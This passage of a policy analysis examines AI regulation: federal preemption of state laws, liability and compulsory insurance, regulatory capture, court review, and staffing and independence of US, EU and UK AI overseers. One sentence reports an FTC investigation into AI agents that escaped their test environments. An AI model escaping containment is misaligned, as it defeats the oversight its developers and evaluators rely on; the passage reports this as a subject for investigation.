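American developers say a separate law in each state would be expensive to follow. So far the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois overlap heavily, and a company can often satisfy all three by meeting the strictest version of each duty. If complying with California's law cost $30 million a year and each similar law added $500,000, complying with all three would cost $31 million. Replacing them with one federal law of equal strength would save about 3%. The savings would be much larger if 20 states passed laws requiring different tests.

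The Great American AI Act, the House draft from June 2026, would override state laws on developing AI models, but not those on using them, for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would move the three states' safety duties into federal law and let state attorneys general enforce them. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and could owe up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

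Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the minimum standard in state law into a federal maximum. States could not respond to a new danger while Congress was deadlocked. The three-year limit reduces that risk, but it also keeps companies from counting on a single rule for long. A federal law could keep most of the savings with less risk by standardising definitions, forms and deadlines while letting states add duties where the federal law has none.

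### Liability and insurance

Liability leaves a company free to find the cheapest way to avoid harm, because it pays only if something goes wrong. Moderate liability may even encourage innovation. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that companies facing higher liability costs introduced more new products, but that very high costs had the opposite effect.

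Liability works poorly when the possible harm exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $20 million. A safeguard that costs $30 million a year and halves the risk would cut society's expected loss by $50 million a year but the developer's by only $10 million, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

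Compulsory insurance could correct this. If the developer had to insure the full $100 billion and the insurer charged according to risk, the safeguard would cut the premium by about $50 million and be worth buying. But if the insurer charged the same price with or without the safeguard, the developer would save nothing by buying it. Insurance would then make the developer less careful, which economists call moral hazard.

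In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts more than make up for moral hazard. An insurer can inspect a company, require safeguards, pay for safety research or refuse cover. These efforts help most when the company would otherwise take too little care, perhaps because it can't pay for the worst outcome, expects a government rescue or is racing its competitors. They add less for small product failures, because customers already punish those.

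Some insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, and some have encouraged clients to comply only on paper or to hide information that could be used against them in court. AI risks are harder to price because insurers have few past losses from which to calculate a premium and the models keep changing. Insurers can't reward safe developers with lower premiums unless they can distinguish them from dangerous ones.

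Trout would therefore require insurance only from a few major developers and only for catastrophic risks. A single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, would cover them all. It would not have to undercut rivals, and each developer would have a reason to watch the others because it would share the cost of their accidents. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owned, because it would then set its own terms. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which did not fund the research. The proposal's main weakness is that an insurer owned by the leading developers could charge newcomers too much or set conditions that only its owners can meet.

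American nuclear law already has a similar arrangement. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress would decide how to handle losses beyond that. A fund like this for AI could give developers a reason to take care and would compensate victims of a serious accident, but it would fall far short of covering a $100 billion disaster.

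## Who oversees the overseers

An insurer owned by the leading developers could set terms that keep newcomers out. Public regulators pose similar risks, because officials who can delay a model or read a company's secrets may misuse those powers or fail to use them when they should. Checking the officials takes time and money, so a government has to decide how much checking is worthwhile.

### How an overseer can fail

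Regulatory capture happens when a regulator gradually comes to serve those it regulates. It usually happens without bribery, because officials depend on companies for information, talk to the same few people every week and may hope to work for those companies one day. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that established companies often want regulation because it can keep out competitors. Capture can therefore make controls too weak for the largest developers and too heavy for everyone else. A captured AI regulator might accept a leading laboratory's own test results while requiring a startup to provide an evaluation that only a leading laboratory could afford.

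Advisers can have conflicts of interest too. In *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon's board, and the old line blurs*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen sits on the Defense Policy Board while his firm has billions of dollars at stake in decisions the board helps to shape. His financial disclosure is sealed, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether his advice is self-interested.

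Excessive caution comes from a different incentive. An official who clears a model that later causes a disaster will face a public inquiry, while one who delays a useful model will probably never hear from the people it would have helped. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing sicker patients. They would judge decision-makers by their process, including whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings, rather than by the outcome. This would reduce excessive caution among regulators only if inquiries examined delays and refusals as well as approvals.

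Officials may also recognise a danger and still not use their strongest powers, as happened with Credit Suisse. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept an independently observed test as a substitute for real use of a power, so a regulator could rehearse withdrawing a model once a year without waiting for an emergency.

A shortage of skilled staff can make oversight both too lax and too strict. Evaluators who don't understand a model will miss some of its dangers. If they know they can't tell safe models from dangerous ones, they may delay all of them.

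If officials use AI oversight for political ends, how strictly they control a developer will depend on its loyalty instead of the danger its systems pose. In 1971 the White House taping system recorded President Nixon discussing how to use the threat of antitrust suits as leverage over the television networks. A politician with power over AI releases could put similar pressure on a developer whose chatbot gave unwelcome answers about the government, controlling it more strictly than the risk warrants while being too lenient with friendly developers.

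An AI regulator would hold details of unreleased models, training methods and security flaws. Officials could pass these to a favoured company or use them for spying, and poor security could do as much damage. In 2016 hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission's system for company filings, and the SEC later accused traders of making $4.1 million from the stolen earnings results. Companies that expect leaks will disclose as little as they can, so officials will know less about the dangers.

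### Remedies and the failures they address

| Remedy | Failures it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate funding and appointment | Capture, political misuse | Voters find it harder to correct a bad regulator |
| Published reasons, including reasons for not acting | Unused powers, capture, excessive caution | Takes up scarce staff time |
| Fast appeals | Excessive caution, political misuse | Mainly companies use them |
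| Court review | Political misuse, excessive caution | Slow, and judges are not engineers |
| Legislative inquiry | Unused powers, lack of staff | Irregular and often partisan |
| Independent audit | Unused powers, lack of skill, abuse of information | Finds problems after the event |
| Limits on moving between regulator and company | Capture, abuse of information | Fewer experts to recruit |
| Purpose limits on data | Abuse of information, political misuse | One agency may be unable to warn another |

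A minister can weaken a regulator through its budget and appointments without changing its rules. A levy on developers at a rate fixed by statute would protect the budget from both ministers and angry companies, while fixed terms protect appointees. Members of the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three of the five may belong to one party. This protection has limits. President Trump dismissed one member, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to shield such officials from removal.

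One of the easiest remedies is for regulators to publish their reasons. A regulator that decides not to act on a warning could publish the date, what it knew, why it held back and when it will look again. Some of this would be too sensitive to publish. Rosenbacke and colleagues have a good rule for company records that would also suit governments: secrecy may cover a record's content but never its existence. The public would then at least know that officials had looked at a dangerous model and cleared it.

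A laboratory that expects $1.2 billion a year from a new model would lose $2.4 billion in sales during a two-year lawsuit, even if it won. A specialist panel that decided the appeal within two weeks would reduce the loss to about $46 million. The order under appeal could stay in force during those two weeks, so the appeal would not put the public at risk.

A developer can appeal against a delay, but the people a model might harm usually have no order to appeal against. If only companies appeal, officials learn that they can avoid challenges by being lenient. A legislature could correct this by letting a public advocate challenge decisions to clear a model or close an investigation.

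Limits on job moves can keep out the experts a regulator needs. *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, praised Britain's institute for hiring people with over 50 years of combined experience at frontier laboratories in its first three months. A ban on recruiting from developers would have prevented that. Mehta suggests a milder rule for the groups that would respond to reports of AI dangers. Laboratory staff could serve on them in rotation but would have to recuse themselves when they had a conflict of interest. A waiting period for people leaving the regulator is easier to justify, and a year may be long enough for most of the technical secrets they know to become outdated.

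Purpose limits restrict what officials may do with information they hold. Under the AI Act, authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their work and must protect trade secrets. An American equivalent could let testers share a dangerous finding with the agencies that need to fix the problem, but bar its use for unrelated purposes such as a tax investigation.

### Court review in Europe and the United States

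Judges are the usual protection against officials who exceed their powers. Under the *Chevron* decision of 1984, American judges accepted any reasonable agency reading of an unclear statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. In that case, a federal agency had required herring boats to carry observers and pay for them, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The statute allowed observers but didn't say whether these boats had to pay.

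AI law could produce similar disputes. A statute might let officials station evaluators at a laboratory without specifying who pays them, or count training compute without specifying whether a distilled model's total includes its teacher's. Before 2024, courts would have accepted a regulator's reasonable answer, but now a judge will choose the best reading. This protects developers from officials who stretch an old law, but it also makes the law harder to apply to dangers nobody foresaw. Congress can avoid much of the problem by expressly letting the regulator define a term, and judges will respect that definition within limits.

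American judges still defer to regulators on technical facts and policy choices unless these are "arbitrary and capricious", for example because officials ignored important evidence or didn't explain themselves. EU judges similarly leave complex technical assessments to the Commission, but they have long decided the meaning of the law themselves, so *Loper Bright* brought the two systems closer. The main remaining difference is proportionality, which lets an EU court ask whether an order's burden clearly outweighs its benefit. An American court generally can't strike down a lawful and well-explained order just because it is too burdensome.

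Lawsuits restrain strict regulators more than lenient ones, because courts in both the United States and the EU can do little about officials who fail to act. Following *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), American judges presume that they may not review a decision not to enforce a law. The EU treaties allow a claim for failure to act only where there was a duty to act, and under the AI Act the Commission "may" evaluate a model but doesn't have to.

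Some decisions also largely escape review. The main American export-control law exempts decisions made under it from the usual procedure for challenging an agency in court. The June directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 used the strongest power that American officials have applied to a model. If officials relied on that law, Anthropic would have had to base a lawsuit mainly on the Constitution, so this power may be one of the hardest to challenge.

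Court review is also slow. Amazon challenged the EU's platform rules in July 2023 and lost in November 2025. An AI developer would probably have replaced the disputed model several times in those 28 months. Judges can suspend a duty before ruling on the case. One suspended Amazon's duty to publish an archive of advertisements within three months of the challenge, but a higher court restored it six months later.

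### The Atomic Energy Commission

Governments that both promote and regulate a technology have a conflict of interest that appeals and courts don't remove. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), created in 1946, is the classic example. From 1954, the same commissioners had to help private companies build nuclear power stations and make sure the stations were safe. At hearings that began in 1972, some government researchers doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work as well as the AEC assumed. Critics argued that the agency was reluctant to find faults in an industry it was trying to create.

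The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. In January 1975 licensing and inspection went to the new NRC, while research and development went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The joint congressional committee that supervised the AEC had a similar conflict, because it was also one of nuclear power's main champions. Congress abolished it in 1977.

Many of the NRC's staff came from the AEC and brought its habits with them. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission under John Kemeny found signs that the AEC's promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. More recently, critics have complained that the NRC is too cautious. An agency whose only task is safety gets blamed for an accident but gets no credit for a new power station. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation should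 not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. The split was still an improvement, because each agency could argue openly for its own aim. But it replaced a bias toward promotion with a risk of excessive caution, so someone outside both agencies has to weigh the two aims.

Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima disaster blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. Japan replaced the agency with a more independent one in 2012.

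National nuclear regulators also review one another through the International Atomic Energy Agency. A country first assesses its own system against the agency's safety standards. A team of senior regulators from other countries then visits for about two weeks, interviews staff, watches inspections and writes a report with recommendations. A follow-up team usually visits a few years later to see what has changed. The reviewers know the work and don't depend on the host government for their careers, but they come by invitation and cannot enforce anything. In 2007 one such team judged Japan's safety agency effectively independent, while suggesting that the law could make this clearer. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, that judgment looked much too generous.

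AI regulators could use the same method to check whether another regulator's staff are competent and its reasons are sound. Someone would have to organise the visits. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland, Norway and 20 other countries have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU supports the idea, but the US government opposes international regulation. Secrecy would be a bigger obstacle than in nuclear power, because a visiting team might learn how another country tests models for hacking or weapons capabilities.

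### Governments that buy, promote and oversee AI

A government that uses AI has a third role, as a customer. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments regulate companies they may depend on for their own operations, investments and tax revenue. Being a customer gives officials leverage and practical knowledge of how models fail. It also gives them a reason to want the next model quickly and to avoid a finding that would force them to switch off the one they already use.

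The Pentagon has taken on all three roles. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* describes a team whose job is to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI. Particle.news' *Trump Orders Rapid AI Integration Across U.S. Military and Intelligence* summarises a presidential memorandum that orders national security agencies to adopt models rapidly from several vendors. Buying from several vendors is a useful precaution because officials can more easily withdraw one company's model if they have another. But the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, also helps test models before release.

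The Atomic Energy Commission's history suggests that the people who approve an AI model should not answer to those who buy or promote it. Governments could separate these roles without duplicating all their technical staff. A single team could test models for everyone, provided it published its findings where possible and a separate official decided how to act on them.

### Who leads the American task force

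President Trump's Super Intelligence Force combines the roles. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton leads it with Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

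*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the task force has no statutory authority and no budget. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force has commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. Its leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate late incident reports. Michael will build the reporting system, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), so an official from a department that buys AI will help decide which incidents are worth reporting.

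The task force has no legal authority, but some of its members lead agencies that can investigate or sue a company that displeases it. Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that escaped from their test environments. The escapes are a proper subject for investigation, but Ferguson also helps coordinate the government's dealings with the same companies, which gives them reason to agree to informal requests. Companies can't appeal against an informal request as they could against an order. The investigation could also make evaluators more hesitant to work on serious incidents, though there is no evidence of this so far.

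Overseers also face pressure not to slow innovation. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes a cabinet divided between those who encourage some oversight, including Bessent and Wiles, and those who fear it will slow development, including Michael. Kupor told Curi that the president's orders are not to bottleneck innovation. The Commerce Department, which runs the voluntary model reviews, also leans towards innovation. Mehta notes that the government redirected its testing centre towards standards and innovation in 2025, and that the centre cannot compel anyone to report an incident.

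Kupor and other officials believe that outside audits and direct reports to company boards rival traditional oversight because they carry consequences under securities law. Directors who hid an auditor's findings from investors could face lawsuits. But securities law mainly protects investors from misleading statements. A company would meet its duty not to mislead shareholders by truthfully telling them that its agents might break into hospitals, even if it did nothing to make the hospitals safer.

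Clayton may also let AI companies set up their own regulatory body, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have one, but the SEC, which Clayton chaired from 2017 to 2020, approves its rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. Without a similar public supervisor, the design of an AI body would come close to giving the companies control of their own regulator.

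### The EU AI Office's staff

The EU AI Office has a statute and formal powers but very few staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, days before its enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives a slightly higher official figure of over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The Commission disclosed that figure because a member of the European Parliament asked for it, which is a simple form of legislative oversight.

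Suppose, for illustration, that a thorough review of a model takes six people three months of full-time work, and that an office of 36 people spends half its time on documents, incidents and meetings. The office can then review 12 models a year. If six developers each release a model every four months, the office will have to rely on the companies' own claims about six of the 18 models. Reviewing all 18 would take about 54 people.

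The EU AI Act has 36 officials, and eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). A larger team could review more developers and spend longer on each review. Until the team grows, AI Founders expects enforcement to depend on complaints. Officials relying on complaints would tend to investigate companies with vocal critics, which are not necessarily the companies with the most dangerous models.

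The shortage predates the rules for frontier models. Before they took effect, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that the office needed more than 200 people to implement the Act. It then had about 85 staff, only around 30 of whom were doing that work. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports a plan to hire 53 more. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the office's funding at €46.5 million, compared with the £100 million Britain's institute started with, and reports that at least two people had left the office for the institute. A levy could close much of the funding gap. At a rate of 0.5%, a developer with €8 billion in European sales would contribute €40 million a year.

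The office also has something of the AEC's conflict. data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* describes the office's mission as supporting those who build Europe's AI future, and lists units for AI safety and for regulation alongside others for innovation and "excellence". According to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*, the office also runs an initiative to strengthen frontier AI in Europe. Since most frontier developers are American, the office may be tempted to go easy on European companies rather than on the whole industry. Moving the safety unit into a separate agency would remove the conflict but break up a small team. For now, giving the unit a separate chain of command and publishing the reasons for its decisions would probably achieve more.

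Three other bodies work alongside the office: a board of member states, a scientific panel of independent experts, and an advisory forum that includes industry and civil society. The scientific panel can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, which makes the danger harder for officials to ignore. The forum was slow to start. Months after applications closed in September 2025, Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* criticized how the Commission was setting it up.

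### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain, by contrast, has a well-staffed institute with no statutory powers. The institute can't block a release, so it can't stifle innovation by being too cautious. The greater danger is false reassurance, because developers decide whether the institute sees their next model, which gives its staff a reason to soften an unwelcome report.

Because the institute has no statutory basis, ministers can also change it without a vote in Parliament. They did so in February 2025, when the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and narrowed its focus towards security. That decision may have been sensible, but a later government could weaken the institute just as easily.

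The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that the government, which answers to Parliament, must ultimately decide what risk is acceptable, using the institute's research to inform its decisions. This division between evidence and judgement is reasonable, but ministers also want AI investment, so the institute should be able to publish its findings before they decide. Any new power to block a model would also need a right of appeal, which the present voluntary system has not required.

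### Whether every checker needs another checker

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards. His question suggests an objection to adding overseers. If developers need a regulator because nobody can trust them to check themselves, the regulator needs a checker for the same reason, and so does the checker. Either the chain never ends or its last member is unsupervised.

The objection that every overseer needs another is weaker because a checker doesn't always have to repeat the work of the one before. For example, a judge who reviews a regulator's order reads the reasons for it and doesn't test the model again. If the regulator's review costs $10 million and each further check costs a tenth of the previous one, even an endless chain would cost only about $11.1 million.

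Overseers can also check one another, so they don't all need to answer to a higher authority. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the United States and the Soviet Union, which agreed in 1987 to admit each other's inspectors to missile sites. Neither trusted the other, and no higher authority supervised both. In a democracy, legislators question regulators, judges review them, journalists report on all three, and voters can replace the legislators.

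Having several bodies check the same AI system works only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose three bodies each miss a dangerous fault 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if there is also a 10% chance that something misleads all of them, such as false data from the developer, they will all miss it about 11% of the time. Adding a fourth body would hardly help, but giving one of the three its own access to the model might help a great deal.

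Extra checkers can also make control too strict. If three bodies each wrongly object to 10% of safe models, independently of one another, and any one of them can block a release, together they will block about 27% of safe models. When many bodies share this power, each may also assume that another has done the checking. It is therefore better to let many bodies see the evidence and demand reasons, but give very few the power to stop a model.

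In late 2026, several American bodies oversee AI, but they have little independence from one another. The Commerce Department's reviewers, the Pentagon and the task force all answer to the president. Congress, the courts and the states do not, so a federal law overriding state AI rules would remove one of the few checks the White House doesn't control.
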